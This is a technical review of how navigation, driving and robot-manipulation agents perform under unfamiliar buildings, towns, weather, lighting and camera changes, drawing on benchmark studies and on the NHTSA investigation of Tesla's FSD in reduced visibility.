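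The standard benchmark, Room-to-Room, uses 3D scans of real buildings from the Matterport3D collection. Its instructions average 32 words, and its paths are about 10 metres long, according to *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). In the original version, the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints, each with a panoramic image. The viewpoints and the passable connections between them form the navigation graph. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, and it succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the target. The training set covers 61 buildings. The "seen" validation set has new instructions for 56 of them, and the "unseen" validation set covers 11 other buildings.

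Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, compared the results of ten earlier systems. Nine had gaps of 9.7 to 30.9 percentage points between seen and unseen buildings. The tenth had no gap, but it succeeded only 31% of the time in both. The problem also occurs outdoors, in the street navigation task Touchdown. Their agent scored 15.0% and 14.2% on the two original test sets, which do not separate areas seen in training from new ones. When they divided the city by latitude and trained the agent on one side, it scored 17.5% there and 5.3% on the other.

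### Looking for the cause by elimination

Zhang and colleagues used a standard agent trained only by imitation. It succeeded in 56.1% of episodes in buildings seen during training and 47.5% of episodes in unseen buildings. They then examined the instructions, the navigation graph and the images in turn.

Directions for a new building might use unfamiliar wording, so the researchers measured how closely each validation instruction matched the training instructions, using two standard scores for shared word sequences. Instructions for unseen buildings matched about as closely as those for seen buildings. In both sets, the agent succeeded more often when the match was closer, but when matches were equally close it still did better in seen buildings. Unfamiliar wording therefore makes the task harder but does not explain the gap between seen and unseen buildings. These scores compare only text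 with text, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow* (2024), a survey, points out that connecting the words to unfamiliar surroundings may still be hard.

To test whether the navigation graph caused the gap between seen and unseen buildings, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with zeros in place of all image features, so it could use only the instruction and the graph. It succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, and they concluded that the graph is not a dominant cause of the gap. With image features, the ordinary agent's success rate was 17.6 points higher in seen buildings but only 6.5 points higher in unseen ones.

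The remaining possible explanation was the images. Nearly every viewpoint on a seen validation path also lies on some training path, so in the seen test the agent sees panoramas it has already trained on. To separate the effect of familiar images from that of familiar buildings, the researchers split each training building in two, either side to side or by floor, and trained the agent on only one part.

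| How they divided the buildings | Paths that meet training paths | Untrained part of the same buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side to side | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.7% |
| By floor | 62.5% | 47.8% | 42.4% |

Much of the loss occurred in untrained parts of the same building, which accounted for 6.3 of the 12.2 points lost in the side-to-side split and 14.7 of the 20.1 points lost in the split by floor. Success also fell with distance from the trained area. In the side-to-side split, it was 56.3% on paths whose farthest point lay 5 to 13 metres from a training viewpoint, and 43.6% at 22 metres or more. At that distance, the agent did no better than in an entirely new building. These comparisons are rough because the groups contain different paths, and longer paths tend to reach farther from the trained area.

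### Replacing image details with categories

Zhang and colleagues suspected the image features themselves. Their encoder was ResNet-152, a network trained to classify photographs, which turned each view into 2,048 numbers. These numbers reflect colour and texture as well as the objects in view. The researchers kept the agent and its training unchanged and tried four coarser descriptions of each view:

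- the classifier's probabilities for its 1,000 photo categories
- the area covered by each of 152 types of object, according to an object detector
- the area covered by each of 42 categories, according to the labels supplied with the scans ("true segmentation")
- the same 42 areas as estimated by a small network from the ResNet features ("predicted segmentation")

The researchers repeated the test on Room-for-Room, which joins neighbouring Room-to-Room paths into longer ones. A negative gap means the agent did better in unseen buildings than in seen ones.

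| Features | Room-to-Room: seen / unseen | Gap | Room-for-Room: seen / unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56.1% / 47.5% | 8.6 | 54.6% / 30.7% | 23.9 |
| Photo categories | 47.1% / 48.2% | −1.1 | 28.7% / 28.9% | −0.2 |
| Detected objects | 55.9% / 50.0% | 5.9 | 48.8% / 32.0% | 16.8 |
| True segmentation | 55.6% / 56.2% | −0.6 | 47.6% / 35.9% | 11.7 |
| Predicted segmentation | 52.6% / 53.3% | −0.7 | 38.0% / 34.3% | 3.7 |

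On Room-to-Room, predicted segmentation raised the success rate in unseen buildings from 47.5% to 53.3%. That rate had been 8.6 points lower than in seen buildings, and was now 0.7 points higher. The small network computed the segmentation areas from the ResNet features, so the features already contained the information the agent needed in new buildings, but the agent had not learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to houses and rooms having their own styles. A sofa produces different detailed features in different houses, but its category stays the same.

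The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of appearance. A list of 42 numbers has fewer details of any kind to memorise than a list of 2,048, and the researchers did not test an equally short list that kept colour and texture. True segmentation contains no colour or texture, yet it left a gap of 11.7 points on Room-for-Room. Agents may still have recognised places from the proportions of wall, door and furniture around them.

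### What a smaller gap is worth

Predicted segmentation reduced the Room-for-Room gap between seen and unseen buildings from 23.9 points to 3.7, mostly because success in seen buildings fell by 16.6 points. Success in unseen buildings rose by only 3.6 points. With photo categories the gap almost disappeared, but the agent did worse in both kinds of building than it did with ResNet features.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on where the robot will work. Suppose a share p of its tasks takes place in new buildings and the rest in its training buildings. On the Room-for-Room figures, predicted segmentation gives more successes overall if 3.6p > 16.6(1 − p), that is, if p exceeds 82%. On Room-to-Room, where unseen success rose by 5.8 points and seen success fell by 3.5, the threshold is 38%. A robot that stays in its training building would do better with the detailed features on both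 tasks, even though they produce the larger gap between seen and unseen buildings.

Two other agents showed a similar trade-off on Room-to-Room. With predicted segmentation, one agent's score fell from 63.9% to 55.0% in seen buildings and rose from 38.0% to 40.6% in unseen ones. The other's fell from 63.8% to 55.2% in seen buildings and rose from 42.7% to 47.3% in unseen ones. In both cases, the gap narrowed mainly because seen scores fell.

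A small gap does have one practical advantage, in that the score in training buildings better predicts the score in unseen ones. But a developer who can set aside a few buildings for testing can measure the score in unseen buildings directly.

### Does the blank-vision test rule out layout?

The blank-vision result shows that the graph alone does not produce the gap, but it does not rule out that agents with working cameras have memorised layouts. As in the repainted houses, a sighted agent may use the appearance of the walls and floors to locate itself on a remembered floor plan. An agent whose images are all zeros cannot do this, so it could show no gap even if memorised layouts caused most of the sighted agent's gap.

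Room-to-Room's unseen buildings change surfaces and floor plans together. A better test would change one at a time, with new surfaces on familiar floor plans and familiar surfaces on new floor plans. The repainted houses test the first case for agents trained in a single building.

Other experiments suggest that the training routes matter too. *Take the Scenic Route* (2020) attributes the gap in performance between training buildings and unseen ones to habits of movement that suit particular buildings. Its method changed which paths the extra training data covered, and the gap shrank significantly.

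Wang and colleagues found a larger effect when they added 800 scanned buildings to the training data and compared two ways of constructing the navigation graphs. In graphs built with an earlier method, 29% of the connections passed through obstacles. Agents trained on these graphs scored 84.4% in seen buildings and 72.8% in unseen ones. Agents trained on denser graphs with no blocked connections scored 79.8% and 76.0%. With the same buildings and image quality, changing the viewpoints and routes reduced the gap between seen and unseen buildings from 11.7 points to 3.8.

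### Editing the look of the training buildings

If agents rely too much on the look of their training buildings, varying that look during training should help. Li, Tan and Bansal (2022) tested this with *ENVEDIT*, which edits the panoramas of existing buildings. The floor plans and most of the contents stay the same, so the original human-written instructions still apply. Half of the examples in each training batch use the original images and half use edited ones.

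The method edits views in two ways. Style transfer redraws a view in a style sampled from a collection of paintings. Image synthesis starts from a map of which category each pixel belongs to and generates a new picture in which the objects look different. If the researchers mask a category in the map, the generator fills that area with something else. This can remove the pictures from a wall, for example. The following table gives success in unseen buildings with two versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images from the web.

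| What the edit changes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| Style | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| Object appearance | 56.2% | 56.4% |
| Style and object appearance | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| Object appearance and object types | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| All three | 54.2% | 56.1% |

Every edit helped, and changing only the style helped most. More extensive changes may have helped less because the generated images were lower in quality or matched the instructions less closely.

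How often the style changed also mattered. With ViT-B/16, success was 58.2% when each panorama had its own style, but 55.8% when a whole building shared one, barely above the 55.1% without edits. This would make sense if agents use appearance to recognise where they are, since they could still memorise a building restyled consistently but could rely less on a style that varied between viewpoints. However, the evidence is mixed, because with ViT-B/32, one style per building still provided 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained.

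Li and colleagues also applied their edits to HAMT, a stronger pretrained agent. On Room-to-Room, its scores rose from 76% to 76.9% in seen buildings and from 66% to 68.9% in unseen ones, so the gap narrowed from about 10 points to 8. On Room-Across-Room, which has longer instructions in three languages, its scores rose from 59.4% to 67.2% in seen buildings and from 56.5% to 62.8% in unseen ones. The gap there widened from 2.9 points to 4.4, even though the agent improved by 6.3 points in unseen buildings. The edited versions combined the predictions of three agents, which accounts for some of the improvement. On Room-to-Room, the best single agent reached 67.9% in unseen buildings.

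### Adding more buildings

Unlike editing existing buildings, adding new ones to the training data varies the floor plan as well as the appearance. Wang and colleagues added nearly 1,300 scanned buildings and generated 4.9 million pairs of instructions and paths for them. In a comparison using 700,000 pairs, increasing the number of extra buildings from 200 to 800 raised success in unseen buildings from 74.8% to 76.3%. Quadrupling the number of pairs from the same 800 buildings added only 0.3 percentage points. Including more generated data from the original 61 buildings in the final training stage lowered success in unseen buildings from 79.1% to 77.1%.

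With the extra buildings, EnvEdit's images and a larger encoder, the agent scored 81% on validation in both seen and unseen buildings, and 80% in the test buildings. The best earlier system had scored 81% in seen buildings and 75% in unseen ones. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) improved the generated instructions and also used PanoGen, which generates new panoramas for the training buildings. Its agent reached 86% on unseen validation and 85% in the test buildings, where people score 86%. The comparison slightly favours the agent because it receives full panoramas, while the people had only a forward view.

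As with CoinRun's levels, Room-to-Room's unseen buildings come from the same source as its training buildings. Even if an agent did equally well in both, that would not show how it would cope with lighting or cameras that the collection lacks.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses a continuous version of Room-to-Room, in which the agent moves forward 25 cm or turns 15 degrees at a time and has to avoid obstacles. Comparisons usually list only scores in unseen buildings, so the gap between seen and unseen buildings is known for few current systems. Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report both scores for *AlphaNav*, a VLA with 2 billion parameters. *FireNav* (2026) reports both for navigation through indoor fires, and *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) for a small agent on the original navigation graph.

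| System | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues, continuous | 60.8% | 53.3% | 7.5 |
| *FireNav*, continuous | 63.0% | 56.6% | 6.4 |
| *Early to Share, Late to Save*, graph | 43.2% | 9.2% | 34.0 |

The gap between AlphaNav's seen and unseen scores is uncertain, because with only 11 unseen buildings, the 95% interval for the unseen score runs from 47.1% to 58.8%. The researchers also used seen episodes to choose the model's settings, which probably raised the seen score. The small agent's gap is 34 points, so some new systems still have the old problem. The small agent uses frozen CLIP features, yet in unseen buildings it does worse than the benchmark's first baseline from 2018, which scored about 22%.

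The strongest systems now do much better in the continuous version. StereoNav, from *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026), uses stereo vision to judge depth and reaches 81.1%. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single forward camera and four basic actions, without training them to navigate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 83.0% and 82.3% of 100 episodes in the unseen buildings, compared with 94% for a human tester. These models have no defined set of training buildings, so a seen-unseen gap cannot be calculated. Zhou and colleagues could not verify whether developers had trained the models on the benchmark, so the models may have already encountered the buildings.

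High scores in unseen scans may also overstate how well an agent would do on a real robot. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested existing agents in a simulator with realistic robot bodies, which can collide, fall and carry cameras at different heights. Success rates were 34% lower than in the usual simulator. In low light, agents that used only colour images did much worse, while those that also had depth sensors were more reliable. The researchers then added new kinds of scenes, including synthetic homes and a scanned laboratory. A simple model with 6 million trainable parameters, fine-tuned on a small amount of data from these scenes, outperformed the previous best method, which had not been trained on them.

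## Driving in new weather and in a new town

Room-to-Room's unseen buildings change appearance and layout together. An early driving experiment came closer to separating these changes by varying the weather, the town or both. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced *CARLA*, an open-source driving simulator, and used it to compare three kinds of driver. For the two that could drive reasonably well, performance fell far more in a new town than in new weather.

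### Two towns, six weathers and three drivers

The researchers trained the drivers in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, and kept Town 2, with 1.4 km, for testing. The training weathers were clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime just after rain. The two held-out weathers were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

In the first of four tasks, the destination lay straight ahead, and in the second it was one turn away. In the third, called navigation, it could be anywhere in town, and the fourth added cars and pedestrians. A route planner gave the driver an instruction at each junction to turn or go straight on, so the driver did not need a street map. An episode succeeded if the car reached its destination within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end an episode.

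The first driver was a modular pipeline. One network labelled each pixel as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or something else, hand-written rules chose points to drive towards, and a conventional controller steered to them. The second was an imitation learner, a single network that turned the camera image, the car's speed and the planner's command into steering, throttle and brake. It learned from about 14 hours of human driving in Town 1. The third learned by reinforcement from the equivalent of 12 days of non-stop driving. On navigation with traffic, they succeeded this often:

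| Driver | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation learner | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learner | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The reinforcement learner's gaps are tiny only because it hardly ever succeeded anywhere. In 2018 the CARLA team released a standard version of the benchmark and tested the two learned drivers again, three times each. These are the imitation learner's average results:

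| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 95% | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| One turn | 89% | 88% | 73% | 74% |
| Navigation | 83% | 76% | 61% | 57% |
| Navigation with traffic | 82% | 78% | 53% | 47% |

With traffic, the score fell from 82% to 78% in new weather and to 53% in the new town. Multiplying 82% by the fraction kept after each change (78/82 and 53/82) predicts about 50% for both changes together. The measured 47% is within the variation between test runs, so this method predicts the combined result well, as it did for PPO in the repainted houses.

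Driving worsened more in the new town than the success rates show, because routes there were shorter, averaging 360 metres compared with 770 in Town 1. If a driver is equally likely to fail on every stretch of road, 82% success over 770 metres means failing on about 2.5% of 100-metre stretches. By the same calculation, the driver failed on about 3% of these stretches in new weather and 16% in the new town. Part of the increase in the new town may come from its having more junctions per 100 metres.

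### Why new weather cost less

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. A driving model trained in varied light cannot rely on one shade of road surface, but it can still rely on features that only Town 1 has.

The held-out weathers were also fairly close to the training ones. Soft rain at sunset combines two conditions that the drivers had met separately, and a cloudy day is hardly more extreme than a rainy one. The modular pipeline even did better in the new weathers than in the old, which the researchers attributed to their choice of weathers. The experiment therefore shows that variety in training helps with similar weather, but not how a driver would do if it had trained only on clear days or if it met dense fog.

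The town test does not isolate layout either. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that Town 2 also differs from Town 1 in its textures and 3D models. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), which used the same two towns, notes that they differ in visual style.

The results don't settle whether the imitation learner did worse in Town 2 because of the town's layout or its appearance. On the straight task, it did as well there as in Town 1, despite the unfamiliar buildings and textures. It did worse once it had to turn, which suggests that the shape of junctions mattered. But a policy could drive straight for 100 metres even if its encoder misrepresented much of the scene, so the new appearance may still have contributed.

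The 2017 and 2018 test results suggest that appearance contributed to the imitation learner's difficulties in the new town. Its success rate there on navigation without traffic rose from 40% to 61% between the two tests, while under training conditions it fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. The CARLA team attributes such differences to randomness and to small changes in how textures looked in the newer version. Repeated runs in 2018 differed by only about 2 points on this task, so chance seems unlikely to explain a rise of 21 points. If the textures were responsible, a slight change in appearance removed a large part of what had looked like a failure to handle new streets.

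### Counting the collisions

An agent could succeed in this benchmark while driving unsafely. In the 2018 results for the task with traffic, the imitation learner strayed into the opposite lane on average once every 50 km under training conditions, every 34 km in new weather and every 2.6 km in the new town. Its collisions with cars, pedestrians and fixed objects add up to roughly one per kilometre under training conditions and one every 270 metres in the new town. Collisions were no more frequent in new weather than in training.

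Codevilla, Santana and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It kept the two towns but varied the amount of traffic and counted an episode with a serious collision as a failure. They also trained an imitation learner with a deeper, pretrained network. It drove much better than the earlier learner but still did worse in the new town than in the training town.

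More recordings did not reliably improve the policy, because most driving is uneventful and additional hours mainly repeated common situations. The policy also learned a shortcut from the recordings. A stationary car usually stays still for a while, for instance at a red light, so the policy associated zero speed with not accelerating, and sometimes it stopped and never set off again. Retraining the same network from a different random start could also change its success rate considerably. The CARLA team's three runs had tested one trained network repeatedly, so the small spread in their results does not measure this source of variation.

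The original test held out only two weathers. The AnyWeather benchmark (2020) covered a wider range of unseen ones.

### From Boston to Singapore

These results are dated, since today's driving models are larger and learn from far more varied data. Many are still end-to-end systems, which learn to plan a path from camera images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one such system, SparseDrive, only on Boston recordings and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, all from a collection of real drives called nuScenes. The researchers measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's and how often following it would have caused a collision. They then let the model adjust itself to the new recordings during the test, which is a form of domain adaptation.

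| Test area | Distance from human path: before / after adjusting | Collision rate: before / after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m / – | 0.01% / – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m / 1.25 m | 0.51% / 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m / 0.90 m | 0.45% / 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m / 0.98 m | 0.10% / 0.06% |

The distance from the human path rose by 74% to 116%. Adjusting during the test reversed between a tenth and just over a third of that increase. Like CARLA's second town, Singapore differs in several ways at once. Its buildings, vegetation and road markings look different from Boston's, and its traffic keeps to the left, so a path that is correct in Boston can be on the wrong side of the road in Singapore.

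The test was also open-loop, meaning that the recording continues along the human driver's path whatever the model plans. The model's mistakes therefore never affect what happens next. The figures show that the model's plans got worse, but not how many drives would have ended in a crash.

*CityGen* (2026) also divides nuScenes by location and reports that both object recognition and planning get markedly worse in unseen cities. It proposes using detailed road maps to generate artificial street scenes in the style of the target city. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) trains its driving systems on less varied conditions than Dosovitskiy and colleagues did, using only dry summer days in the countryside, and tests them in other scenes, seasons, weathers and times of day. Eight of the nine versions of its method beat the strongest earlier approach under the new conditions.

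### Changing one thing on the same road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests one change at a time, using 100 pairs of routes in a recent version of CARLA. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. The first contains a standard CARLA situation, such as a construction site blocking the lane, and the second changes one aspect of it. The researchers tested seven learned drivers. They also wrote a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data to check that the altered routes could still be completed.

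| Driver | Input | Standard routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (VLA) | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | full simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

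The learned drivers lost 22.8% of their successes on average. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, dropping from 85% to 58%, although it does not use a camera. It receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so a failure of vision cannot explain the drop. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It had learned to change lanes for cones and did not do so when the lane was blocked without them.

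The researchers broke down the losses of the four strongest learned drivers by type of change, using a score that combines the success rate with penalties for infractions. The score fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles or familiar ones in unusual arrangements, and by 54% when it needed behaviour that was rare in training, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. Snow or stickers on stop signs, the closest of these tests to a pure appearance shift, made no difference to three of the four drivers.

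As in the 2017 experiment, changes that mostly affected the image reduced performance less than changes that required different driving. However, *Fail2Drive* has no weather category, so it does not show how these driving systems would perform in fog or low sun.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented concern about driving software in difficult light and weather on public roads involves Tesla. Its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as writing at the time that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains,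 so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

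On 18 March 2026 the regulator moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754. The suspected defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

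Tesla started work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it said that a new "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when the warning system update had gone out or which cars had it.

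Tesla's public statements have been more confident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asked the company to justify a list of them, including Musk's remark that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a company post saying it can drive in a whiteout. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Some of Tesla's case is not public because the company requested confidentiality for an entire response in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla did not immediately answer a Bloomberg News request for comment when the investigation moved up a stage, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026).

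Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, some time after 13 October 2026.

The nine crashes cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than in clear weather, or than a human driver in the same fog, without figures for how far it drives in each condition. The regulator has asked for monthly mileage, but not broken down by visibility. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that could have hidden some crashes.

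### Missing and misread information

A camera-based driving system can miss a vehicle in fog because the image contains no information about it or because the encoder fails to use that information. Let s₁ be an empty road and s₂ the same road with a lorry stopped 60 metres ahead. In thick fog, v′, the two situations may produce exactly the same image, so that φ(s₁, v′) = φ(s₂, v′). Every encoder then gives the same features for both, and no amount of training can make a policy brake for the lorry without also braking on the empty road. In thin haze, the lorry is still visible as a faint grey shape. An encoder trained in clear weather may fail to detect that shape, but better training could correct this.

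The argument that old behaviour still works after a change of appearance therefore applies to thin haze but not to thick fog. Thick fog hides the situation from every encoder, and it also changes the correct action, because a car that cannot see far ahead has to slow down or hand over control.

A late warning makes this worse. Suppose visibility is 50 metres and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the software reacts to an obstacle within half a second, the car can stop in time from speeds up to about 83 km/h. If a driver has to take over first and needs two and a half seconds, the limit falls to about 51 km/h.

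The suspected defect in Tesla's software involves both problems. Fog can hide the vehicle ahead, but the fog itself is visible in the image. A warning system only has to recognise the fog, so its failure to do so may be a misreading even in a crash where nothing could have revealed the hazard. The public documents do not show how many of the nine crashes involved a vehicle that was invisible to the cameras. One check would be whether a person or another detector can find the vehicle in the recorded frames. If so, the cameras captured it.

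If photon counting works as Tesla describes, the sensor's raw readings still register the vehicle despite glare, and better processing can recover it. The regulator asked how many of the warning system's training images show fog, glare or dust, which would help show whether unfamiliar appearance is the problem. It also asked how far away the sensors can detect an object in each condition, which would help show whether information is missing from the readings themselves. It requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

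A second sensor can detect what a camera misses, as the depth sensor did for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' agents when the camera lens was dirty. But it helps only if the policy has learned to use it. In one of *Fail2Drive*'s tests, a large wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest driving models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TransFuser++ drove into the wall like the others, even though the photograph does not affect the distances its LiDAR measures.

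## Changing one factor at a time in front of a robot arm

A table in front of a robot arm is much easier to control than a house or a town, because researchers can change the tablecloth and leave everything else as it was. *RoboSnap* (2026) tested six changes to a real workspace, one at a time: moving the object by about 10 cm, adding fruit and cubes, turning off the room light, laying a tablecloth, moving the camera, and starting the arm from a different pose. The instruction and the target object stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute any drop in success to a single change.

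Changes in lighting, table texture, background and object texture are appearance shifts, and a new camera pose is a viewpoint shift. Moving an object is a layout shift, like moving walls or roads in navigation and driving. Distractors, which are irrelevant objects on the table, mainly change the image, but they can also obstruct the arm.

### A ranking from 2023

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, ranked such changes by difficulty on a real robot and in simulation. The real robot had one arm, a mobile base and cameras in its head. It ran RT-1, a policy that chooses movements from the last six camera images and a written instruction. The policy was trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, all filmed with the head at the same angle. In each test, the robot had to pick up one of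 six named objects, such as a Pepsi can, from a cabinet top. The researchers tried two or three new versions of each factor, with 12 attempts per version.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Distractors | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |
| Table texture and background | 55.6% |
| Table texture and distractors | 50.0% |

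With so few attempts, small differences mean little. A new background reduced successes by the equivalent of one attempt in 36, and the ranking of table texture and camera angle could easily be due to chance. The gap between these two and the milder changes is much clearer.

The researchers used the same patterned paper for new backgrounds and new table textures. Performance fell by 3 points when the paper was behind the workspace and by 39 when it was under the objects. As in the repainted houses, the size of the drop depended on which part of the image changed. The training data may also have affected the results, because it contained many different backgrounds but only one camera angle.

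For the simulated tests, the team built Factor World, which has 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors. They trained small networks on three tasks and tested seven factors. Backgrounds, distractors and lighting were again easier than table textures and camera positions. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and moving the whole table was about as hard as changing its texture. Training in 100 varied environments instead of 5 reduced the largest generalisation gap from about 40 points to less than 10. The gaps for camera and table position roughly doubled as the researchers widened the range of positions, so a factor's rank depends partly on how large a change the tester chooses. The object's position on the table does not appear in the ranking because it already varied between training episodes.

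Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs of changes lower the success rate no more than the worse change does alone. On the robot, the success rate was 50.0% with new distractors on a new table texture, compared with 52.8% with the new texture alone. If the two changes had caused failures independently, the rate should have been about 46%, but the test was too small to distinguish 46% from 50%. The evidence from simulation is stronger, with 16 of 21 pairs giving a success rate within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone.

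The robot's scores come from a policy trained with two kinds of image augmentation. Random crops, which cut a slightly different section out of each image, helped most with new camera angles and, more surprisingly, new table textures. Random changes to colour, brightness and contrast also helped with table textures. Training on recordings of unrelated tasks, such as opening a fridge, helped too. Only 35% of the demonstrations came from the setting used in the tests, and a policy trained on those alone did worse under the altered conditions than one trained on all the demonstrations.

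### Later rankings

These results are dated, since RT-1 is from 2022 and the simulated networks were small. Later studies agree with only part of the ranking. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested two RT-1 policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of its workspace. They found the same divide between severe and mild changes. The kind of table texture also mattered, as new patterns lowered success on the real robot by 25% and new plain colours lowered it by only 4%.

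*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reports a different order. It introduces a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 kinds of change, and trains four of its five models on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tests three VLAs trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, under 15 kinds of change. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests simulation-trained VLAs on real robots.

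| Study | Largest effects | Smallest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, real robot | Camera angle, table texture | Background |
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Camera pose, table texture | Lighting, distractors |
| Pumacay and colleagues | Distractors, object colour, lighting | Object size |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Unfamiliar objects, object position, distractors | Lighting, blur and contrast |
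| *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* | Distractors | Lighting |

Differences in training data and model design probably explain much of the disagreement. Changes in lighting greatly reduced performance in Pumacay and colleagues' tests, where the demonstrations had no variation in lighting. They had little effect on the VLAs, which Sedlacek and colleagues attribute to the varied visual conditions in DROID and to pretraining on images and text. The effect of moving the camera depends on how a model represents the scene. Two of Pumacay and colleagues' models used depth readings to reconstruct the scene in 3D before choosing an action, and they still performed well after the camera was moved, unlike the models that worked directly from flat images. *RoboLab* (2026) found that the success of recent policies still depended strongly on the exact position of the camera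 on the robot's wrist.

The studies also measured effects differently. Sedlacek and colleagues scored the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. They counted improvements as well as losses in their ranking, and a new viewpoint sometimes raised the score.

Even if pairs of changes rarely compound, many changes at once can severely reduce success. When Pumacay and colleagues changed everything at once, their models lost at least 75% of their successes. The success rate of one model, PerAct, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. Training PerAct on demonstrations with all the changes raised its success rate to only 27.5%, so about 7 of the 28 points lost were not recovered even when the changes were familiar. One reason is that changes to object size, weight and friction, which were among those tested, can make the task itself harder.

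### Colosseum V2

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, expanded the benchmark to 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. The tasks include stacking cubes, hammering a nail, opening drawers and passing a bottle from one arm to the other. There are 19 kinds of change:

- 11 visual changes, covering colours, textures, lighting, distractors and camera pose
- 4 changes to the instruction
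- 3 changes to the size or starting position of objects
- 1 condition that combines everything

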